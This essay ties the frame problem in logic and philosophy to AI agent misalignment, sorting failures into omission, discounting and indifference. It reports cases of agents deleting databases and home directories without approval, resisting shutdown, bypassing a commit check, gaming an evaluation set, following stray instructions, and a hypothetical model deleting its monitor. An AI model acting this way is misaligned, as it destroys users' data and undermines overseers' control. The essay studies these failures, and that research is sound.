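# How an agent's objectives decide what it treats as relevant, and why that matters for alignment

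## What it means for a fact to be relevant to an agent

An agent is anything that chooses actions in order to bring something about, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. No agent can consider every fact about its surroundings, and its goals largely determine which ones it does consider. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. If the robot's job is to make tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup from the pot. If its job is to clean the cupboard, the relevant fact is that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood. The robot's movement and the resulting state of the kitchen are the same in both cases.

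Suppose a robot making tea moves a cup that has a spoon in it. The spoon moves too, so the robot's record of where the spoon is becomes wrong. Most programs in the older, logic-based style of AI would leave that record unchanged, because they revise only the few facts they expect an action to change, and the spoon has no part in the robot's goal. The robot still makes the tea successfully, but the kitchen's owner may have trouble finding the spoon later. One version of the frame problem, a term philosophers borrowed from logic, is how a reasoner could find what bears on its task without checking everything it knows. This problem matters in practice now that AI agents handle money and files for other people, because an agent may overlook a fact its user cared about a great deal.

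### Agents, objectives and principals

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes along the way, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. An agent's objective is whatever its makers built or trained it to bring about, or whatever someone has told it to bring about, and the two can differ. For example, a company may train a coding assistant to produce code that passes tests, and a user may then ask it for code that colleagues can maintain. Which objective governs what the assistant does is a factual question about the assistant, and it is often hard to answer.

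An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, as a house seller is the principal of an estate agent. AI agents tend to have several principals, and a fact can matter to one of them but not to the others. For example, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models counts the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users as principals.

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. Definitions of misalignment differ enough to change the answer to almost any question about it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "misalignment" only for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. If the system did not know, the harm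 counts as a mistake. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which deals with agents that operate computers, defines an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task, whatever the agent knew. Such an action may still be clumsy, or fail. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, counts breakdowns that a developer had to correct. In some, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction, and in others it did not grasp what the developer meant beyond the literal words.

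An agent that destroys something valuable without realising it has therefore made a mistake by DeepMind's definition, but taken a misaligned action by the definition for computer-use agents. In the coding study, the classification would depend on whether the developer complained. Measuring how much misalignment comes from overlooked facts requires a broad definition, because DeepMind's narrower one excludes most of these cases. A workable broad definition is behaviour that departs from what the principal wants, excluding honest attempts that fail for lack of skill, though the boundary is blurry because noticing what matters is itself a skill.

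### Relevant to the agent, relevant to the principal

A fact F is relevant to the agent if the agent would act differently depending on whether F is true, with everything else the same. It is relevant to the principal if the principal would want the agent to act differently depending on whether F is true. In symbols, these conditions are a(F) ≠ a(not-F) and a\*(F) ≠ a\*(not-F), where a(F) is the agent's action if F is true and a\*(F) is the action the principal would want in that situation. A relevance error occurs when only one of these inequalities holds.

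In the more familiar kind of error, a fact matters to the principal but the agent's behaviour does not depend on it. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI system that makes a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, which nobody had told the system. An agent can also make the opposite error and act on information that should not affect its behaviour. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line and found that many finished the user's task but also carried out unrelated instructions they had come across along the way.

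Some bad behaviour falls outside the definition. An employee with a grudge who deletes a file *because* it is the only copy has made no relevance error. The employer would want that fact to affect what the employee does, and it does, but it leads the employee to delete the file instead of protecting it.

### Language models that act

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), software picks a token, and the cycle repeats. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the rule for picking can make a model's behaviour more cautious or more creative. Because the picking usually involves some chance, the same model in the same situation may act differently from one run to the next, so experimenters report how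 often each behaviour occurs.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the conversation, any documents and the results of the model's earlier actions. A fact outside the window can affect what the model does only if the model learned it in training or can infer it from the window's contents.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, a scoring rule rewards some of the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more common. Developers use it after text-prediction training to turn a model that continues documents into one that completes tasks.

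Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is the most direct evidence available of what a model took into account, but it is incomplete because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour.

The model needs tools to act. A surrounding program gives it a list of commands it may issue, such as running code or sending an email. The model writes a request, the program executes it and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that such requests can transfer money or modify files irreversibly, without the user noticing immediately.

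### Omission, discounting and indifference

Suppose a research group's server is nearly full, and someone tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes. The agent deletes the only copy of a folder of old interview recordings. Quite different things could have led to the deletion, though the group's loss is the same in each case.

Perhaps the agent sorted the folders by size and age, deleted the biggest one that nobody had opened in a year, and never considered whether a backup existed. This is omission, where a fact that matters never enters the agent's reasoning. The agent may have had no way to learn the fact, as with the funeral, or it could have found it with a single command but did not look.

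In another version, the agent found a log entry saying that the folder's last backup had failed. It reasoned that the entry was probably out of date and that a research group would surely keep a second copy somewhere, so it deleted the folder. This is discounting, in which an agent notices evidence but explains it away.

In the last version, the agent wrote, in effect, that this was the only copy of the recordings, that nobody could recover them after deletion, that the group would probably want them, and that the task was to free 50 gigabytes. Then it deleted the folder. This is indifference, because the agent accepted the fact and understood the consequences but gave them no weight.

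Accidents close to this one have happened. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus was doing a routine task when it chose to "fix" a problem by wiping the company's data without human approval. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had full access to the machine, tried to redefine the name for the user's home directory so that it pointed to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux calls this an honest mistake. If so, it is closest to omission, though a false belief about where a name points is not quite the same as a fact that never came up. Knowing only that a database was wiped, we can't tell which of the three happened.

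### Interventions that tell them apart

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that concerning behaviour is not enough to establish misalignment, because confusion can also produce such behaviour. An investigator can change what the agent knows and see whether it acts differently. This is unusually easy with a language model, because researchers can edit what the model has seen and rerun it from a chosen point in the record of its work, as many times as they like. They call this resampling.

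In the server example, the investigator would first add a plain line to the list of folders saying that the recordings have no backup. An agent that had merely omitted the fact should then spare the folder. An agent prone to discounting may explain the new line away as it did the log entry, so the investigator has to make the evidence undeniable, for example by having the backup system answer the agent's own query by reporting that no other copy exists. If the agent acknowledges the fact in its reasoning and still deletes the recordings, more information won't help, and someone has to change its objective or take away its power to delete.

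The right remedy depends on why the model misbehaved, and some remedies take much more work than others. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them would probably be enough. But a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter.

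The same post describes ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, which looks like omission, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to improve a prompt so that an older model would get better at mathematics problems in general, and gave it a set of problems for checking progress. It often wrote material from those problems into the prompt, which raises the score without making the older model better at mathematics in general. It stopped when the researchers made it state after every turn whether it was running that risk, even though they had given it no new rule or information about the problems.

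Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. The model stopped resisting once the prompt said explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority, and the paper concluded that it had been misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. That may well be right, but an explicit order would also override a real but weak tendency to keep going. A clean test has to hold the instructions fixed and vary only the fact. In the server example, the words "no backup exists" should appear in the output of some command, because coming from the user they would amount to a request to leave the folder alone.

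### Mixed cases

Real agents do not fit neatly into these categories. In another experiment from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers told Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for a certain class of programming error to a software library and then commit its work. The library was already full of such errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, without fixing all the errors. In its chain of thought, it often remarked that fixing everything would be a lot of work, which sounds like indifference. It also gave justifications, for instance that its own approach was more proper than the user's, which sound like discounting. Plain ignorance does not explain the behaviour, because the model never advised leaving the errors in place when the researchers described the situation to it in the third person. The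 workaround rate also fell steadily as they reduced the number of errors, so the amount of work was relevant to the agent, although it should not have been for the user's purposes. The researchers call this real laziness. They saw no attempt to cover it up and found no substantial evidence of misalignment in the narrow, knowing sense, though they concede that their tests could have missed it.

Discounting a fact and being indifferent to it often overlap. Accepting an unwelcome fact would often mean abandoning the task, and an agent that gives little weight to the harm has little reason to do that. Such an agent may stop only when the evidence is very strong. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a model kept attacking real systems despite repeated hints that they were real, and mostly stopped only when told so unambiguously.

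Omission is no easier to distinguish from the others. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts a system as knowing something if researchers could in principle read it off the network's internal activity, even when the model cannot put it into words. By that standard, the system may still have "known" a fact that appears nowhere in its chain of thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a network drives an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it, in which case there may be no single answer to what the system knew.

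### The question for alignment

A fact is relevant to an agent if the agent's behaviour depends on it. Read literally, this definition makes indifference a relevance error too, since an indifferent agent's behaviour does not depend on the fact. But if indifference counts, the claim that misalignment is a matter of relevance becomes nearly true by definition and gives no guidance on what to do. It is more useful to ask how much misaligned behaviour comes from omitting or discounting facts, which the right information could correct, and how much comes from indifference, which it could not. Anthropic's constitution names both harmful values and limited knowledge as sources of unsafe behaviour, so at least one leading developer expects to encounter both.

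Omission is probably harder for an overseer to deal with than indifference. If an indifferent agent reasons openly, its chain of thought shows that it knew the fact. An omitted fact leaves no trace there, so the overseer has to learn of it from another source. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes informed oversight, in which the overseer learns everything the system knew when it produced an output and checks whether the system's reasons were acceptable. The paper acknowledges that this would not catch harm the system did not know about. A count of users' complaints, such as the one in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, would also miss such harm if the user had overlooked the same fact as the agent.

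## The frame problem in logic

The frame problem arose from an attempt to build a program that would decide what to do by proving that a plan would work. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed giving such a program its knowledge as sentences of formal logic. The program would then look for a sequence of actions that it could prove, from those sentences, would achieve its goal. McCarthy and Hayes found that the designer has to write down both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, which is nearly everything.

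### Situations and the telephone example

A situation, in their terminology, is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so the program has only some facts about it. A fluent is a property that can vary from one situation to another, such as where a person is or whether it is raining in a certain place. The expression result(a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when someone performs action a in situation s.

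McCarthy and Hayes give the example of a man who wants to talk to a friend. He has a telephone and a phone book, the friend is at home, and the book lists the friend's number. Looking up a number leaves a person knowing it, and dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. These premises don't prove that the man can talk to his friend by looking up the number and dialling it, because they don't rule out that the telephone disappears, or that the friend goes out, while he is reading the phone book. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding a premise that looking up a number doesn't change whether the man has a telephone or whether his friend is at home, and conceded that the addition was ad hoc.

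### Painting an object and then moving it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same gap with two actions and two properties. Object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program has two effect axioms, which are sentences about what an action changes:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

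The program can derive that A is blue after the painting and that A is in the garden after the move, but not that A is still blue after the move. A conclusion follows in logic only if it is true in every case the premises allow. The only axiom about colour concerns painting, so the premises allow a case in which moving A turns it green.

Two frame axioms, which are sentences about what an action does not change, repair this:

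- If x has colour c before Move(x, p), it still has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at position p before Paint(x, c), it is still at p afterwards.

The program can now infer that A is blue after the move, because it was blue before. This sequence doesn't need the axiom about position, but without it the program couldn't infer where A is if someone moved it first and painted it second. Both axioms cover only the object that someone paints or moves. If there is a second object B in the house, the designer needs further axioms saying that painting or moving A leaves B unchanged.

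With M actions and N properties, a designer needs almost M × N frame axioms, because most actions do not affect most properties. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 pairs. If each action changes five properties, 500 pairs need effect axioms and the other 99,500 need frame axioms. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) puts the worst case at twice M × N, since a true-or-false property needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Somebody has to think of all these axioms without leaving any out, and the program has to reason with them, even though a modern computer could easily store 200,000 sentences. Each additional action requires another thousand or two.

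### The law of inertia and why classical logic cannot express it

People don't need such a list because they assume an action leaves things unchanged unless they have evidence otherwise. Researchers call this assumption the common sense law of inertia. If a designer could state it once in logic, it would replace all the frame axioms.

The obstacle is that classical logic is monotonic, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Conclusions drawn from default assumptions sometimes have to be withdrawn. Suppose the program concludes that A is still blue after the move, and is then told that whoever moved A dropped it into red paint. It should give up the first conclusion, but classical logic keeps it alongside the new one, which produces a contradiction. The designer could write the exceptions into the rule from the start, but they are endless, and the program needs a usable rule before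 anyone has thought of them all.

In the 1980s, McCarthy proposed a technique called circumscription. The designer writes one general rule that a property which holds before an event also holds afterwards, unless it is *abnormal* with respect to that event. The designer then lists the known changes as abnormalities. For example, being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep. The program would still have to prove that every other pair of property and event is not abnormal, so circumscription adds an axiom that, roughly, nothing is abnormal unless the other axioms imply that it is.

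A model is any complete history that fits the axioms. It is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. Circumscription lets the program conclude whatever is true in all the minimal models. Researchers hoped these would be the histories in which nothing changes without a reason.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested that hope on a very small example. They were at Yale, and their example became known as the Yale shooting problem, especially after a revised version of the paper appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). It has four axioms:

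1. A certain person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, the gun is loaded.
3. If someone shoots the person while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Properties that are not abnormal with respect to an event persist through it.

Someone then loads the gun, waits for a while, and shoots. Waiting has no effects in these axioms. Any reader will expect the shot to kill the person.

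Checking whether circumscription gives this result requires finding the minimal models. Every model has at least one abnormality. If there were none before the shot, the person would still be alive and the gun still loaded, so the shot would produce one by axiom 3. A model with exactly one abnormality is therefore minimal, and there are two such models.

| | Expected history | Rival history |
|---|---|---|
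| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive, with respect to the shot | being loaded, with respect to the wait |

In the other history, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason. This is absurd, but it adds only one abnormality, the unloading, and removes another, the person's death, because a shot from an unloaded gun changes nothing. Each history has an abnormality that the other lacks, so both are minimal. The program may conclude only what is true in both, so it can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead after the shot.

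A person reasoning about the example works forwards in time. The gun is loaded and nothing happens to it, so it is still loaded when someone fires it. The rival history comes from working backwards, assuming that the person survives the shot and inferring that the gun must have been empty. Circumscription counts abnormalities without regard to when they occur, so it does not favor either direction. Hanks and McDermott describe a repair due to Yoav Shoham, which prefers histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. They also point out that this would not suit every case, since after a wait of several years it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

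Their broader complaint was that the preference for late changes is what produces the right answer, and that writing it as a more complicated circumscription axiom adds little understanding. That seems fair. Circumscription was originally attractive because one general principle, "as little change as possible", would settle every case without anyone having to reason about guns in particular. According to Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, McCarthy's own example, about blocks that one can move and paint, failed too because it also had minimal models that nobody intended.

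### One axiom for each property

A group of researchers returned to classical logic and listed what could have caused each kind of change, instead of what each action leaves unchanged. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example from Andrew Haas: if a robot was holding an object and no longer holds it after an action, then that action was putting the object down. This implies that no other action makes the robot let go, so one sentence replaces a long list of frame axioms.

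Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, made this into a general recipe. The designer writes effect axioms as before, and then assumes that they cover every way in which the property can change. From these two ingredients one can mechanically derive a successor state axiom for the property. It amounts to this: the property holds after an action if and only if the action made it hold, or it held already and the action did not end it. For colour, writing Colour(x, c, s) for "x has colour c in situation s", the axiom is:

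Colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ⇔ a = Paint(x, c), or [Colour(x, c, s) and a ≠ Paint(x, c′) for every other colour c′]

For object A, the first action is Paint(A, Blue), which satisfies the part before "or", so A is blue. The next action, Move(A, Garden), is not an act of painting, so the part before "or" fails. But A was already blue, and the move did not paint it any other colour, so the part in brackets holds and A is still blue. The proof needs no frame axiom about moving, but the designer does have to state separately that moving and painting are different actions.

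The saving comes from the variable a, which stands for any action. The same axiom implies that opening a door, turning on a light and electing a prime minister all leave A's colour unchanged. A system with 1,000 properties and 100 actions therefore needs 1,000 successor state axioms. Soutchanski adds one axiom per action stating when the action is possible, for a total of 1,100. The system also needs statements that different actions are distinct (100 actions form 4,950 pairs), but a simple program can write these out. Most successor state axioms are also short. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, note that an axiom's length is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect the property, which is small for most properties.

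The drawback is that this approach assumes the designer has missed nothing. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, also by Schubert, gives the example that a wall changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. A program with this axiom would prove that a red wall stays red when someone scrubs it with bleach. Because the logic is monotonic again, the designer can't fix this by adding a sentence about bleach, which would contradict the existing axiom. The designer has to replace that axiom with one that mentions bleach.

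Reiter's subtitle calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that it works for actions that happen one at a time, take no time and have definite effects, so it does not cover tossing a coin. Later work relaxed many of these limits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical form of the problem as more or less solved.

### Failed preconditions and indirect effects

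Axioms about what an action changes are of little use if the action fails. McCarthy and Hayes listed ways the telephone plan could go wrong: the page with the number may be missing, the number may be inked out or misprinted, the line may be down, or the friend may fall ill. The designer could add a condition to the axiom for each of these, but it is always possible to think of another. This is the qualification problem. McCarthy and Hayes suggested letting the program conclude that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, but warned that the idea was tentative. Reiter's approach ignores minor qualifications and treats the conditions the designer has listed as the complete set. A program built that way will treat the call as certain to go through whenever those conditions hold.

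The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. When the robot takes the tea-cup out of the cupboard, the spoon in the cup comes out too, without the robot moving it directly. A successor state axiom for position that mentioned only the object the robot moves would imply that the spoon was still in the cupboard. The designer can extend the axiom to cover objects inside other objects, but this approach assumes that the designer can work out all such indirect effects in advance and write them in, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption.

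Default rules work better here. In 1980 Reiter proposed one called the frame default. Under this rule, a program concludes that a property that held before an action still holds afterwards, unless that would contradict something else it can derive. The Yale shooting problem made researchers doubt the rule, although Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a different default, about abnormality. By 2001 the frame default was part of a working program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space if several parts of its control system failed. In that program, flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position. All further effects follow from rules describing the rest of the system, and whatever those rules don't change stays as it was.

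### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Fewer axioms do not necessarily mean less computation. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it. Successor state axioms solve only the first. A program that used them to update its whole description of the world would apply 1,000 axioms after every action. A plan of 20 actions would take 20,000 steps, nearly all of them to establish that something has not changed.

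Most programs in the logic-based tradition avoid this by updating only those entries in their stored description of the world that an action is expected to change. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. McCarthy and Hayes had suggested something close to it in 1969, comparing it to ordinary programming, where giving one variable a new value leaves the others unchanged.

The strategy is fast because the program never checks the entries it leaves alone, but this also lets errors go uncorrected. The spoon's position is relevant to the kitchen's owner but not to the robot, so the robot's entry for it becomes false and stays false. This can happen even when the logic is faultless, because the error is in choosing which entries to revisit.

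### What the designer has already chosen

All these methods start from a fixed vocabulary. In their version of the logic, Brachman and Levesque explicitly assume that all changes result from named actions and that there are no hidden events. The properties are fixed too. Somebody has decided that the program will represent colour and position, say, but not weight or ownership, and no theorem about successor state axioms helps determine whether that was a good decision. Fodor's objection to the law of inertia and proposals to penalise an agent for side effects both depend on the same choice, because it determines what counts as a change.

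In a logic-based version of the agent that has to free 50 gigabytes on a research group's server, the designer has supplied properties for the size of each folder and the date someone last opened it, and an action for deleting a folder. The agent can correctly prove that deleting the interview recordings frees enough space and leaves all the other folders intact. But if the designer included no property for whether a backup exists, none of the agent's axioms can refer to backups. Because of this omission, made before the agent started work, it can't derive that the recordings are gone for good, however long it reasons.

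A designer who knows what a program is for can often choose its vocabulary well, as the Space Shuttle program's designers evidently did. Choosing one is much harder for an agent whose users may ask it to do anything a computer can do, because the list of properties that might matter is as open-ended as the list of reasons a telephone call might fail.

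## How philosophers widened the frame problem to relevance

Suppose a designer gave a program every property that might matter and correct axioms about what each action changes. The program could then prove endless things about any plan, but it would still have to find the few that bear on whether to carry it out. Philosophers took up this wider problem in the late 1970s and kept the logicians' name for it. They were asking about people as much as machines, since people evidently manage it somehow.

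### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1's failure is one of omission, because it has this fact in its memory but never works out that the bomb will come along with the battery.

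The designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. Its reasoning is correct, but any plan has endless consequences, and logic does not rank them by importance.

So the designers add a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The new robot, R2D1, sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, adding each one to a list once it finds it irrelevant. Even if every label is correct, R2D1 has to derive an implication before it can label it, so it does all of R1D1's work plus the labelling. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky making the same point about logic: adding an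 axiom can only permit more theorems, so axioms about relevance leave the unwanted theorems in place and add new ones about their irrelevance. A useful robot would have to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

Better predictions would not have saved these robots. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. Only the last should stop it, but R1D1 can't tell that from the probabilities. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is different from the problem of induction, which concerns what the past entitles us to believe about the future. The philosopher James Fetzer disagreed, arguing that both problems concern which inferences about the future are justified.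 Dennett's example seems to answer him, since all of R1D1's beliefs about the future are justified and it still can't use them in time.

People do much better. Dennett describes going to the kitchen at midnight to make a turkey sandwich and pour a beer. He would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned, the beer explosive or the plate dirty, and he suggests that we judge an agent's intelligence by asking what it would do in cases like these. A fact is relevant to an agent if changing the fact would change what the agent does. A huge number of facts were relevant to Dennett's snack-making in this sense, and he can't have checked them one by one.

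One explanation is that people rely on expectations. Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving programs stored stereotypes of common situations, called frames and scripts. A program with a script for making a snack would assume that everything was normal and react only to departures, such as a glass glued to the shelf. Dennett thought this worked well as long as the world stayed close to the script. In effect, though, the designers have solved the problem in advance for the situations they thought of. When something else happens, the program carries on inappropriately, like an insect following an instinct, until a designer adds another case.

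### The quarrel over the name

Several AI researchers thought the philosophers had misunderstood the frame problem. Patrick Hayes, who had coined the term with John McCarthy, wrote that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Drew McDermott subtitled his reply "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he and McDermott considered essentially solved. He liked McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the general one.

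Dennett had already apologised for taking the term "frame problem" and applying it more broadly. He argued that solving the narrow problem might only push the difficulty into another part of the broad one, in which case the name should go to whatever remained unsolved. McCarthy agreed with almost everything else in Dennett's paper. He also remarked that most existing programs worked only because people had debugged the collection of facts they ran on, and that such a program might begin to draw false conclusions if it were given additional true facts. A program that gets worse when it is given more true facts clearly has no reliable way of finding what is relevant, so the researchers' complaint about terminology, though justified, left the wider problem unsolved.

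### Fodor's argument that anything could matter

Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that some mental processes, such as vision, escape the problem by drawing on very little information. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them and find them equal, because the visual system doesn't use what you have just learned. Fodor calls such processes informationally encapsulated. Deciding what to believe is not encapsulated because, as in science, information from any source might be relevant.

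In the example of the research group's full server, the date of a funder's audit has no apparent connection with disk space, but it is a strong reason to leave the folder alone if the funder requires the original recordings at each audit. Nobody could have listed audit dates in advance as relevant to deleting files. Checking facts one at a time would not help much either, because the date matters only in combination with the funder's rule. An agent with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to consider.

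Fodor's other claim is that how well a belief fits depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. Suppose a log entry reports a failed backup. Someone who thinks the backups run reliably every night will find it simplest to believe that the entry is out of date. Someone who has heard that the backup machine caught fire last week will find that far-fetched, even though the sentence expressing the belief is the same. A classical computation, as Fodor understands it, responds only to the form of the symbols it is working on, and their form doesn't show how well they fit with everything else. To check the fit, a program would have to consult the rest of its beliefs, which would take far too long. Fodor concluded that no rule applied locally can pick out what is relevant, and that classical computation therefore can't explain how people form beliefs.

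Fast search doesn't solve this problem, because a program that can search a huge store of information without reading through it still needs something to search for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second. But someone has to type in the words, and similarly, an agent with a good index could find every mention of audits on the server almost instantly only if something prompted it to look for them.

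Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, tries to explain how limited parts could produce flexible thinking. In his proposal, sentences of ordinary language combine the outputs of several specialised systems, and a creative sentence generator supplies suppositions to test. The mind then chooses between explanations using the principles it already uses to interpret what other people say and decide whether to believe them. Carruthers thinks this process could run in a reasonable time. If so, Fodor was wrong to think that only an encapsulated process is practical. The proposal still depends heavily on the generator, which would have to come up with the supposition about the audit.

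Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars (2005) proposed a way to do without the central search. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. Each process checks only whether its own information is relevant to whatever currently occupies a shared workspace. The processes that rate their information most relevant put it into the workspace, the others respond to it, and the cycle repeats. In R1's case, a process that dealt with explosives would respond to the plan to move the wagon by adding its information about the bomb. The process that dealt with wall colours would add nothing, and no part of the system would have to search all of R1's information.

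Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a blog post, objects that Shanahan and Baars underrate the task. They treat it as a search through a very large set, for which good techniques exist, but the set of sentences that Dennett's robots might consider is infinite. For example, the wheels will turn fewer than a thousand times, fewer than a thousand and one, and so on. This is a serious problem for R1D1, which derives consequences one after another. It seems less serious for a workspace, because a finite number of processes can respond to a plan without listing its consequences. It is harder for Shanahan and Baars to explain why the explosives process should respond strongly and the wall-colour process weakly, because dividing the judgement of relevance among many processes doesn't explain how each one makes it.

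### When to stop thinking

In his 1987 essay "Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres", Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot that has examined ten thousand of its beliefs and found nothing alarming can't tell whether the next one concerns a bomb. It can't safely assume that everything else stays the same until it has found everything its action changes, and it has no way of knowing that it has.

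McDermott answered that people can't do this either. Novice chess players lose games by missing the consequences of moves, although they have all the information they need. Under Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, an agent is rational if it does well with the time and computing power it has, even though this means it sometimes stops thinking too early. Deise (2008) contends in a doctoral dissertation that Fodor's argument rests on a standard of rationality that nobody could satisfy.

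Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, press the same objection with an example. You have invited your grandmother to dinner, and you decide to cook osso bucco because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specialises in the dish. You have far more evidence than that about her tastes, perhaps including a remark that good veal is impossible to find nowadays. You don't go through it all, and your choice is still reasonable. Sperber and Wilson add that if rationality required considering all the available evidence, it is hard to see why that should include only your own memories and not libraries and other people's memories.

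Fodor replied that saying people stop early does not explain how they stop in the right place. Setting a good limit on what a reasoner considers requires some idea of what is relevant. This seems right. If R2D1 had a ten-second timer, it would act before the bomb went off, but whether it acted sensibly would depend on whether it had considered the bomb in that time.

Fodor also suspected a regress, since choosing a rule of thumb is itself a decision that requires relevant information. That part of the argument is weaker, because a few simple cues can trigger a rule of thumb without anyone choosing it, much as a loud bang makes people turn their heads.

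Several problems share the name "frame problem". The logical frame problem is how to write down what an action leaves unchanged. The problem Dennett raised in 1978 is which beliefs to revise after acting. A reasoner with any task also has to limit how much material it examines so that it finishes in time, and make sure that most of that material is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly distinguishes a computational problem from an epistemological one. Timers, indexes and rules of thumb limit how much the reasoner examines. Richard Samuels (2010) defends them, arguing that a technique which usually finds a good part of what is relevant is enough, because people don't find all of it either. But people find what is relevant often enough to survive and to do everyday tasks such as making a sandwich, and a limit on the amount of thinking doesn't explain that success.

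Sperber and Wilson define the relevance of a piece of information by its effect, which is how far it lets someone form or revise beliefs, and by the effort of processing it. More effect makes it more relevant, and more effort makes it less so. Suppose you have a lottery ticket and the prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. Learning that you have won $500 is more relevant than learning that you have won one of the three prizes, because you also learn which one. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent riddle, which has the same effect but takes more effort to work out. In the riddle, exactly one of two statements is true: that you did not win $500, and that 49 is not the square root of 2207. The second is true, since 49 squared is 2401, so the first must be false and you have won $500.

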